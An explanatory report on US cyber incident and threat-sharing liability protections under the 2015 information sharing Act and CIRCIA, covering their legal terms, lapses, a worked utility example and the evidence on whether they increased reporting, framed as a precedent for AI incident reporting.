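# Cybersecurity reporting protections as a precedent for AI incident reporting

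## The two cybersecurity laws and why they protect those who report

Cybersecurity reporting protections are legal rules that limit the consequences an organization faces for telling the government or another company about a cyber threat or attack. In the United States, they come mainly from two federal laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that voluntarily share technical information about threats. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents and ransom payments, and it protects the reports they file. Legislators have since drafted bills, some with similar wording, that would require AI developers to report their own incidents, so the two cyber laws serve as a precedent for AI incident reporting.

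The main government recipient of information under both laws is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The 2015 Act has the same initials, and headlines often call it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency and three years older.

### Why an organization might keep quiet

Suppose intruders break into a hospital's network through a flaw in its billing software. The hospital's engineers are the first to learn how the intruders got in, what they did and which internet addresses they used. Every other hospital with the same software could use that information right away, but the first hospital gains little by sharing it and may be harmed if it does. Patients may sue, a regulator may investigate or newspapers may report the story, and in each case the most damaging document may be one the hospital wrote itself. Its lawyers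 therefore have good reason to advise it to say nothing, or to report so little that it helps nobody.

Congress passed the 2015 Act because federal agencies did not know the extent of the threats at the time and lacked the information to counter them, according to *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Much of that information was in private hands. A similar worry has now arisen over AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on November 20, 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). This is expert opinion rather than measured evidence, but lawmakers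 acted on the same diagnosis in 2015.

### The legal terms

Civil liability is the responsibility to pay for harm, or to obey some other court order, after losing a lawsuit. The hospital could face a suit over the breach itself, in which patients might argue that it guarded their records carelessly. This is called underlying liability, and it exists whether or not the hospital reports the breach. The hospital could also be sued for reporting, for instance if the material it gave CISA contained private data or if sharing it broke a confidentiality clause in a contract. A law that forbids suits over the act of sharing or reporting grants submission immunity, which does not stop the patients from suing over the breach.

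Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit, before trial, when each side can demand relevant documents and sworn answers from the other. Because of discovery, a report can hurt the hospital even if nobody sues over the report itself, since lawyers suing over the breach will want the hospital's own account of what went wrong. An evidentiary bar keeps them from getting the report and any papers the hospital made only to prepare it. They can still get the server logs, which exist for other reasons.

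Privilege is a right to withhold certain communications even in discovery, especially confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A client who shares such an exchange with an outsider usually loses that right. Hospitals often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a breach, so a report that draws on the findings could allow an opponent in a lawsuit to obtain them. Both cyber laws have a provision to prevent this.

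The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies, and the states have comparable laws. A journalist or a competitor could therefore request the hospital's report once CISA has it. A disclosure exemption keeps them from obtaining it, but does not by itself stop one government office from passing the report to another, possibly the hospital's regulator. A regulatory-use bar addresses that risk by prohibiting governments from using the reported information to regulate or penalize the organization that supplied it.

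"Safe harbor" is the loosest of these terms. It means any rule that spares a party a specified penalty or liability if the party meets set conditions, so people who support a "safe harbor for reporting" may have quite different rules in mind. One such rule might protect the hospital from being sued for filing a report, which is submission immunity. Another might excuse the hospital from paying damages to its patients because it had followed a recognized security standard. That rule removes underlying liability, and the patients bear the loss.

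### The 2015 Act

The 2015 Act created a voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, private entities may monitor and defend their computer systems, and may share information about identifying and countering cyber threats with each other and with the federal government. Federal agencies must have procedures for sharing their own information with outsiders, in both classified and unclassified form. The scheme has no size or industry requirement, so a bank, a software firm and the hospital can all take part.

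Participants mostly share cyber threat indicators, which are technical information that describes or identifies a threat, such as a malicious website, the activity of a known attacker, or a newly discovered technique. An indicator need not reveal much about its source. The hospital could share the addresses its intruders used without explaining how it failed to keep them out. Before sharing, a company must remove personally identifiable information. This condition reflects the main argument of 2015, when the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill discussed at length privacy and limits on the government's use of the data. Recent reviews by inspectors general have not found violations of the condition.

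In return, the Act protects companies from liability for the monitoring, defending and sharing it authorizes, but not for suffering a breach. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law (competitors who exchange information can otherwise be suspected of collusion) and the shared information from federal and state disclosure laws.

CISA exchanges this information mainly through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free system that dates from 2016. To join, an organization signs an agreement and sets up a server that connects its security equipment to CISA's server. Indicators then pass between the machines in close to real time. The Act also protects companies that send information by hand or through an industry body. The Congressional Research Service notes that AIS primarily carries indicators supplied by government agencies, although the Act is usually described as a way to get information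 out of companies.

### Lapses, renewals and the dispute in the Senate

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, write in CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) that the expiry date was meant to force a fresh debate about the liability protections and civil liberties. Since the ten years ended, Congress has extended the Act for short periods, with two gaps.

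| Period | Status of the 2015 Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To September 30, 2025 | In force | Original ten-year term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | No extension passed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | Short-term extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | No extension passed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2026 |
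| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding law |

Bureaucracy Times takes the dates of the two gaps from CISA's guidance. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the extension to the current expiry date of December 11 in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. During a gap, companies can still share information, but the Act's protections do not cover new activity. AIS might well survive a permanent expiry, since the Department of Homeland Security had begun building it under other legal authority.

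It is unclear how well the later extensions covered the earlier gaps. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, described the February 2026 law as renewing the Act retroactively from September 30, 2025. CISA's guidance, as Bureaucracy Times relays it, lists two periods without protection. Both can be true, because Congress can let a law lapse and later renew it retroactively. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have known that Congress would do so.

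A long renewal has supporters in both parties and both chambers, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has not agreed to it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment, unrelated to the protections for companies that report, that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to the agency's part in content moderation during the Biden administration, and Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the Act.

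Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One does only that, while the other would also have renamed the law and applied the liability protections retroactively to the first lapse. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a renewal of the same length, with some amendments, but the full House had not taken it up by October 2026. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

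Supporters now hope the annual defense policy bill will include an extension. The House version, which passed on July 22, contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Thirty-five business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House language.

People who want the Act to continue disagree about how long a renewal should last. Cordero and Peirce would make it permanent because, they argue, ten years under a sunset clause produced uncertainty and no reliable reform. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that a medium-term renewal would be better because Congress could use the time to update the Act's definitions for AI. The definitions don't currently mention AI specifically. Daniel thinks it could be argued that the existing wording covers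 much of what AI requires, but he would rather Congress write it in.

Congress had not renewed the Act by December 7, four days before the deadline. Federal funding runs out the same Friday night, and every extension so far has been part of a funding law. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that Senate leaders were preparing one large package that could combine funding with the defense bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. A week earlier, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) had described another stopgap, into February or March, as the most likely outcome. Without a renewal, the Act will lapse for a third time.

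### CIRCIA

Congress passed CIRCIA after officials lost faith in voluntary reporting. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces the law to SolarWinds, the Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020 that spread through updates to widely used network software, and to the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. Both made officials worry that the government would not learn of major incidents unless the victims chose to report them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure. CIRCIA has no expiry date.

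Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a covered organization will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The statute leaves CISA to decide exactly who is covered. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that the proposed rule covers an organization in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy or health care, if it either exceeds the small-business size limit or meets a criterion specific to its sector. A large hospital company, for example, would be covered because of its size.

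An incident would qualify under the proposal if it had any one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The affected systems need not be critical infrastructure, so an attack on a power company's payroll system could count. Companies complained at public meetings in June 2026 that this would send CISA too many reports of little value. They also objected that the reports could put details of many companies' system designs, security controls and unrepaired weaknesses in one government database, which an attacker would want. CISA replied that a company with few facts at 72 hours can file a supplement later.

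The two laws therefore gather different information. Under the 2015 Act, companies and agencies can share indicators in any direction, and an indicator may help someone else avoid an attack. A CIRCIA report goes to the government and describes an incident that has already happened to the organization filing it. It is much more likely to contain evidence against that organization, which changes the purpose of the protections. Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, so protections are needed to get companies to share at all. CIRCIA makes reporting mandatory, so its protections can only make reports fuller and more candid, and answer the complaint that the state is forcing companies to produce evidence against themselves.

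### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and received hundreds of comments. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal reporting duties. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency a substantially similar report on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement to share the report with CISA. But CISA identified no existing requirement in its proposal that would qualify.

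CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for a final rule. It then announced the public meetings, which a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed from the spring to June 2026. In July the administration's regulatory agenda set a September target for publication, which CISA also missed. CISA sent a draft final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget on October 1, but the text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA went to meet the objections, as Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

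The rule was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and on November 23, according to Bureaucracy Times. Such a review can take up to 90 days, which would run to the end of December. As of those reports, CISA had issued no final rule and the CIRCIA reporting duty had not taken effect. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Private companies report voluntarily, using a form that CISA expanded on November 9 to ask, among other things, whether an incident involved malware, social engineering or an insider. They can seek protection from disclosure under a separate program for critical infrastructure information.

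## What the protections cover and what they leave open

The 2015 Act's protections are in sections 1503 to 1507 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, and CIRCIA's reporting duty, enforcement powers and protections are in sections 681b to 681e of the same title. Neither law removes underlying liability. The largest difference between them is that only CIRCIA has an evidentiary bar.

| Protection | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
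|---|---|---|
| Submission immunity | Bars suits over monitoring systems and over sharing or receiving indicators or defensive measures, if the company meets the Act's conditions (1505) | Bars suits based solely on submitting a report (681e(c)(1) and (2)) |
| Evidentiary bar | None | Covers the report and any record made for the sole purpose of preparing it (681e(c)(3)) |
| Regulatory-use bar | Governments may not use shared information to regulate lawful activities (1503(d)(4), 1504(d)(5)) | Governments may not regulate the victim with information they have solely from its report, unless they accept CISA reports as meeting their own reporting rules (681e(a)(5)) |
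| Disclosure exemption | Federal, state, tribal and local records laws (1503(d)(4), 1504(d)(3)) | Federal, state, tribal and local records laws (681e(b)(2)) |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government waives neither (1504(d)(1)) | Reporting waives neither (681e(b)(3)) |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies may exchange indicators and help each other against threats (1503(e)) | None |
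| Underlying liability | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### The earlier model from 2002

Congress had already used several of these protections in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which covers security information that organizations voluntarily give the government. The president's original proposal dealt only with freedom-of-information requests for material about vulnerabilities. A House committee extended it to a broad new category of information and added some of the other protections industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

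To qualify for protection under section 673 of the U.S. Code (2024), a company must state on its submission that it expects protection. The information is then exempt from disclosure. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. But governments and private parties can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently, and CIRCIA later included a similar limit.

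The 2002 law does not bar suits over the act of submitting information. It also covers only voluntary submissions, which the U.S. Code defines as those made without an agency using its legal powers to compel them. Congress therefore needed new protections when it made reporting mandatory. The 2002 law is still the basis of the program Mascellino describes for companies that voluntarily report incidents to CISA.

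### Conditions on immunity in the 2015 Act

Section 1505, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to dismiss suits against private entities for monitoring computer systems for cybersecurity purposes, whether the systems are their own or, with written consent, someone else's. It gives the same protection for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, such as a firewall rule that blocks a malicious address.

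The Act also authorizes companies to operate defensive measures. Section 1505 does not mention this activity, though summaries of the Act often describe it as protected. If someone sued over harm caused by a defensive measure, the company would have to rely on the authorization itself.

A company has immunity for sharing indicators only if it meets several conditions in section 1503 of the U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It must remove details that it knows to be personal when it shares an indicator and that are not directly related to the threat, so it does not lose immunity through an honest oversight. It can check each indicator itself or use software to do so. It must also secure the indicators it holds and obey any lawful restrictions their supplier placed on their use.

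Companies may share with each other by any route, but sharing with the federal government is more restricted. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, indicators that a company sends by email, web form or automated connection must go through the Department of Homeland Security's process. The two exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator already shared, and communications about a threat with the company's own federal regulator. An email to the FBI about a new indicator would normally fit neither exception. The company could still lawfully send it, since the Act does not restrict reports of suspected crime, but it could not count on immunity if someone sued over the email.

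The other protections have limits of their own:

- **Regulation.** The regulatory-use bar protects "lawful activities" and activities that follow mandatory standards, in the words of the U.S. Code. A regulator could argue that a company that broke a security rule was not acting lawfully, and so has no protection.
- **Privilege.** The promise that sharing waives no privilege applies to information given to the federal government. A company that sends its lawyers' findings to another company has no such promise.
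- **Contracts.** Section 1507, the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, leaves existing and future contracts intact, while section 1505 bars suits over sharing. It is unclear which would prevail if a customer sued a company for sharing an indicator in breach of a confidentiality clause.
- **Competition.** Companies may exchange threat information, but they may not use the exchange to fix prices, divide up markets or organize boycotts.

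If the Act expires, information that companies shared while it was in force keeps its protection.

### CIRCIA's protections, clause by clause

Section 681b of the U.S. Code requires a CIRCIA report to describe, where applicable, the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited and the defenses the victim had in place. A ransom report must give the amount paid. CISA must make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and one of those agencies may regulate the victim.

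Section 681e of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, sets out what federal agencies and everyone else may do with a required incident report. The same rules apply to voluntary reports.

Subsection (a) lets federal agencies use reported information for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious harm, to protect children and to prosecute certain crimes, including any offense that arises from the reported incident. It also contains the regulatory-use bar, which applies to federal, state, local and tribal governments, but only to information they obtained "solely" through the report to CISA. A regulator that learned the same facts from a news story or its own inspection may act on them. Governments may also draw on reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

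The bar on using reports for regulation does not apply if a regulator expressly allows companies to meet its own reporting requirement by filing with CISA. In its proposed rule, CISA (2024) gave the example of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipelines and railways. The TSA has companies under its cyber reporting rules report to CISA, so it may use those reports for regulation.

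Under this exception, companies that avoid a second filing by having a regulator accept their CISA report lose the regulatory-use bar. The bar also doesn't apply if CISA accepts a report made to another agency in place of its own, because CISA interprets the law as not extending the bar to information that an agency collects under its own authority.

Subsection (b) exempts reports from disclosure, protects privilege and trade secrets, and ensures that submitting a report does not break the rules against private contact with an official who is deciding a matter that affects the company.

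The immunity in subsection (c) covers only lawsuits "solely based on the submission" of a report, and only if the report followed CISA's rule. In its proposal, CISA explained that a company can still be liable for the incident itself if the claim has a separate basis, such as a violation of state consumer protection law. The company can also still face criminal charges.

The evidentiary bar applies in any proceeding before a federal, state or local court or regulator, but it protects very few documents. It covers the incident report itself and documents created only to prepare it, such as a draft or an email asking an engineer to confirm a detail. In CISA's view, the bar would not protect a forensic report that the company commissioned to find out what happened, even if the company copied some of the findings into its incident report, because the forensic report had another purpose. Privilege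 might still protect the forensic report if lawyers commissioned it.

CISA applies the same distinction to criminal investigations. An agent could not attach a CIRCIA report to a search warrant application, but could use the facts in the report to support the application.

Under subsection (d), CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares information from a report with other infrastructure operators or the public.

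CIRCIA also treats personal information differently from the 2015 Act. CISA considered making companies remove unrelated personal details before they file, but decided this would make the deadlines harder to meet. Under the proposed rule, CISA would find and delete those details itself.

### The subpoena route

Under section 681d of the U.S. Code, if CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident or ransom payment, it first asks the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand the information over. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

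An answer to CISA's first request for information has the same protections as a report, but an answer to a subpoena does not. If the director concludes that facts in a subpoena response may justify a regulatory penalty or criminal prosecution, CISA can give them to the attorney general or a federal regulator, who may use them for that purpose. The statute explicitly lifts the bar on regulatory use in such cases.

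The proposed rule goes further and would remove every protection from information that a company supplies under subpoena, including the disclosure exemption and the evidentiary bar. CISA reasoned that Congress had not explicitly extended the protections to this information, and that the risk of losing them would encourage companies to cooperate earlier. Anything the company later told CISA about the incident would also be unprotected. The final rule could change these provisions, but not the power to refer cases, which is in the statute.

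The threat of a subpoena gives a company a strong reason to answer CISA's first request, but a much weaker one to report on time. A company that misses the 72-hour deadline, waits for CISA to ask and then answers fully keeps its protections. It has still broken the law, and if it is a federal contractor, CISA could refer it to officials who can suspend or bar it from government work. But CISA's proposal does not include a fine for late reporting alone.

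The incentive to report is weakest when an attack is easy to hide. CISA cannot question a company about an incident it has no reason to suspect, and protections for reports do nothing for a company that never writes one. Hiding an attack becomes riskier once CISA starts asking questions, because knowingly giving a false answer is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

### Example: a water utility

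Suppose hackers break into a privately owned water utility through a server with a known flaw. The manufacturer had issued a patch months earlier, but the utility never installed it. The attack cuts off water to part of a city for two days. Assume that CISA's final rule is in force, covers the utility, and keeps the protections as proposed, and that the utility reports the attack within 72 hours.

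A utility's report to CISA might name the manufacturer of a server and describe the server's flaw. If the manufacturer sues the utility for that disclosure, the court must dismiss the suit because it rests solely on the submission of the report.

A restaurant owner who had to close for two days sues the utility for negligence because it failed to install the patch. The suit concerns the utility's conduct before the attack, so CIRCIA does not bar it. The owner cannot obtain the report or its drafts, but can ask for maintenance records and question the utility's engineers under oath. Whether the owner wins depends on state law.

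The owner's lawyers also ask for the server logs that show when the hackers entered and what software was running. The utility has to hand over relevant logs, as it would in any other lawsuit, because it did not create them for the report. CIRCIA may even help the owner, since it requires the utility to preserve data relevant to the incident.

The state's water regulator may not fine the utility based on information it has only from the report. But it knows about the attack because the taps ran dry, and it can use its own powers to demand the maintenance records. If the state lets utilities meet the state's reporting rule by filing with CISA, the regulator can also use the information in the report. Even then, the wording of the evidentiary bar seems to keep the report itself out of a hearing, so the regulator would have to prove its case with other records.

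The regulator's position would be less clear if the attack had caused no visible disruption and the regulator had learned of it only from the report. Opening an inquiry because of the report could itself count as using the report to regulate.

If a journalist files a records request for the report with CISA and the state, both must refuse. The journalist can still interview customers, read the public filings in the restaurant owner's lawsuit and request the state's other records about the utility.

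Suppose the utility had shared only the hackers' internet address with CISA under the 2015 Act. If it used the prescribed channel and met the other conditions, nobody could successfully sue it for sharing the address. The journalist could not obtain the submission from the government, and the regulator could not use it to regulate the utility's lawful activities.

The restaurant owner's suit would go ahead as before. The owner could also ask the utility for the message it sent to CISA, since the 2015 Act does not bar its use as evidence. The message might show when the utility knew about the attack, but the internet address in it would not reveal the missing patch. The 2015 Act would not require the utility to preserve its logs.

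Sharing the address would not satisfy CIRCIA either, because the 2015 Act leaves other reporting duties in place. If the utility sent nothing more, CISA could request the missing information and then issue a subpoena. Section 681d, which gives CISA these powers, does not apply to state and local government bodies, including a utility owned by the city.

### Whether the protections hide fault

One objection to these rules is that they conceal fault from the people it harmed. In the example, the report may contain the utility's clearest account of its mistake, written within days of the attack. The restaurant owner cannot read it, despite having helped pay for the agency that holds it. The state regulator may be unable to act on it, and the public cannot check whether the utility gave its customers the same account it gave CISA.

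CIRCIA's protections cover the report, but the facts remain available elsewhere, such as in a utility's maintenance records and server logs. If CIRCIA had never required the report, a restaurant owner who wanted it would have had no such document to ask for.

This reply is convincing for a plaintiff who has already reached discovery, or for a regulator that can demand records. It is weaker for someone who has not yet sued. Plaintiffs must usually set out a plausible claim before a court lets them demand documents, and a customer who does not know about the missing patch may be unable to do that. Journalists have no right to discovery. The forensic report may also be privileged, in which case outsiders would have to reconstruct the attack from raw logs and testimony.

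Companies have the opposite complaint. A commentary on Federal News Network argues that officials who cannot use a report in litigation could still use it as a "roadmap" to the same data in the company's files, and calls this a critical weakness of the proposed rule. CISA's search-warrant example shows that the concern is realistic, at least in criminal cases. Congress could address this concern by also barring evidence that investigators find with the help of a report, but companies could then make their own records harder to use against them by reporting those records first.

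## Whether the protections increased reporting

Supporters of the 2015 Act say its protections led companies to share more information. This assumes that fear of liability was holding companies back, that the Act reduced that fear, and that companies shared more as a result. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The Act might have reassured lawyers without leading their companies to share more, or sharing might have grown for another reason, such as a better system for doing it.

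### How far fear held companies back

According to the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), corporate lawyers before 2015 feared antitrust prosecution because the law did not explicitly allow competitors to exchange threat information. They also worried about privacy claims if a company passed on personal data by mistake, and about records requests that could expose trade secrets. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, remembers a period when heavy legal vetting slowed projects. Such recollections are good evidence that lawyers worried, but not of how much information companies withheld.

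Some industries shared threat information even without the protections. Banks exchange it through FS-ISAC, one of the industry bodies known as information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). A spokesperson told the trade newspaper American Banker that FS-ISAC has done this work since 1999 (*Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed*).

ISACs can reduce legal risk by contract. The technology industry's ISAC offers its members non-disclosure agreements and guarantees anonymity, and the health industry's ISAC has similar arrangements, according to Health-ISAC's *A Looming Deadline*. A contract between members cannot stop an outsider from suing or a regulator from investigating, so it protects them less than a statute would. Contractual protection was still enough for many banks, which shared information for 16 years before Congress acted.

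### Whether the Act reduced the fear

The clearest sign that the Act reassured companies came when it first lapsed, in October 2025. While the protections were in force, companies usually told their lawyers that they shared threat information but did not consult them about each item. Two weeks into the lapse, business leaders were involving lawyers much more, according to Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025). The article relies on industry sources, some anonymous, and the software lobby group it quotes by name wanted the law renewed. But it describes a specific change in how companies made decisions, which is more useful than a general statement of concern.

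Axios also reported that companies were nervous about sharing information that exposed their own flaws or showed they were at fault for an attack. The Act never removed that risk, because it leaves underlying liability in place and does not bar shared information from being used as evidence. Some companies may therefore have felt safer under the Act than they were.

Other companies still worried about sharing information while the Act was in force. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) presents findings for 2023 and 2024 from the inspectors general who audit the agencies responsible for the Act. The Justice Department told them that some companies believed sharing could raise legal and competitive issues, including antitrust problems, and that some expected cooperating with law enforcement to have business and regulatory consequences.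 The report was published in December 2025, but the auditors finished their fieldwork in August, before the Act first lapsed, so these companies were worried about antitrust law despite an express exemption from it.

The evidence is secondhand, however. The Justice Department was describing what companies thought, and the joint report's description of its methods mentions interviews with agency officials but not with companies. There is no estimate of how many companies held these views, and no indication of whether they knew about the exemption.

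At least one fear, that information shared under the Act would be used as evidence in criminal cases, seems to have had little basis in practice. Senior prosecutors generally told the auditors that they could not recall any such case, though the department does not keep count.

### The AIS record

AIS has the longest published series of figures on sharing under the Act. The data in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The indicator totals include defensive measures.

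| Year | Indicators shared (millions) | Non-federal participants | Federal participants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | Not given | 74 | 30 |
| 2017 | 1.7 | 155 | 33 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 219 | 33 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 223 | 45 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 252 | 52 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 129 | 21 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 117 | 18 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 71 | 17 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 87 | 18 |

The legal protections did not change during these years, so a change in the law cannot explain either the growth or the decline. The protections may still have had an effect, since companies might have shared even less without them. But AIS began after the Act passed, so it has no earlier baseline for comparison.

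The number of indicators is a poor measure of companies' willingness to share because one large participant can change it substantially. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, which accounts for nearly all of that year's fall. The Act's immunity is for private entities, so the agency's departure doesn't show whether immunity works.

One company accounted for most of the rise in 2024. It runs a cybersecurity platform, joined AIS in March 2024 and passes on indicators that its customers contribute. DHS OIG found that it supplied 89% of the indicators in AIS's public collection and 83% of those in the federal collection.

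The annual total is the sum of these two large collections and a much smaller one. It appears to count the same material twice, since the company put more than 4 million indicators into each of the large collections. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, only modestly above the year before.

More indicators did not necessarily help the people meant to use them. According to IC OIG, the Justice Department received about 184,000 through AIS in 2023 and 123,000 in 2024, although the total number of indicators had grown almost tenfold. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. DHS OIG (2022) had earlier found limited progress on the quality of threat information in 2019 and 2020, when the number of indicators more than doubled.

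The number of non-federal participants is a better measure, because each organization counts once and decides for itself whether to join. That number more than tripled by 2020, then almost halved in a single year. DHS OIG faults CISA for doing too little outreach to recruit new participants. In 2024, DHS OIG recommended a strategy to recruit and retain participants, and CISA had not finished carrying it out a year later.

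Weak outreach is a plausible explanation, but the auditors had little direct testimony to support it. They asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all of them private organizations. Those 10 found AIS useful, so their replies do not explain why others left.

Technical problems may also have contributed. CISA officials told the auditors that many commercial security products did not properly support the data format AIS uses. CISA shut down the older version of the system in May 2023, and the number of non-federal participants fell from 117 to 71 between 2022 and 2023. Some organizations may have left rather than set up a new connection, though the inspector general does not draw that link.

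Critics treat the decline as proof that the Act failed. The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) argues that the private sector has "voted with its feet" and that Congress should let the law expire. Part of its evidence is the 93% fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022, though one federal agency accounted for most of that fall. It also gives the peak number of non-federal participants as 304, but that figure includes federal agencies.

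Its stronger argument is that ISACs and commercial services provide better information than AIS, because their analysts check it and explain what it means for a particular industry. But the Act's immunity and antitrust exemption also cover companies that share through an ISAC, so if ISACs have done well, the protections may have helped. The decline of AIS is a reason to repair or replace it, but has little bearing on whether companies should keep their legal protection.

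### Two favorable federal assessments

In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and non-federal entities. Its evidence came from its own earlier reports and those of the inspectors general, which established that agencies had written the required procedures, that they removed personal information before sharing, and that the Act had led to automated sharing tools.

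GAO also stated that non-federal entities had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. This seems to conflict with the banks' experience since 1999, unless GAO meant automated sharing with the government. Either way, its finding is mostly about what agencies built and did. A company might use a free government system because it is convenient, regardless of what its lawyers think of the immunity.

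In their joint report of December 2025, the inspectors general also concluded that sharing had improved over the previous two years. They had interviewed officials, reviewed policies and tested examples of shared information. Their report includes the large increase in AIS indicators in 2024, most of which came from one company.

These assessments are compatible with the fears that the Justice Department described, because the Act could have given willing companies better ways to share while leaving others unconvinced that sharing was safe. But neither GAO nor the inspectors general isolated the effect of liability protection, which would have required comparing similar companies with and without it, or the years before and after 2015. Congress had asked the inspectors general to check how agencies were carrying out the Act, not to measure that effect.

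### The lapses as a natural experiment

The lapses of the 2015 Act look like a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one condition and leave others roughly as they were. The Act's protections no longer covered new sharing, but CISA kept AIS running, as it had promised in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). If immunity was the main reason companies shared, sharing should have fallen sharply.

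Many people expected companies to share less information if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired. A Democratic Senate staffer suggested sharing could fall by perhaps 80 to 90%, as reported in CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*, although others doubted the effect would be so severe. A former Defense Department adviser predicted to the Wall Street Journal that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate*. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also thought the number of threat indicators shared would probably fall.

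During the first lapse, the CyberScoop opinion article *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* appeared to confirm these predictions. It claimed that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. It attributed the figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners, but did not name these sources, link to any data or give the number of indicators before and after.

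Michael Centrella, who wrote the article, is head of public policy at SecurityScorecard, a company that sells cyber risk services. The same claim appears in SecurityScorecard's *Critical Update*, a summary of a conversation between Centrella and the company's chief executive, where the figure is "approximately 70%", again without a dataset. The two sources therefore amount to one unsupported claim, which is too weak to use as a measurement of the lapse's effect.

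People who run sharing organizations gave a different account. Soon after the first expiry, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the group had detected no change, but that it was too early to expect one. Larry Clinton, who leads the Internet Security Alliance, had not seen much change either, especially among large companies. FS-ISAC said it did not expect the expiry to affect sharing. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he still had not seen "too much change".

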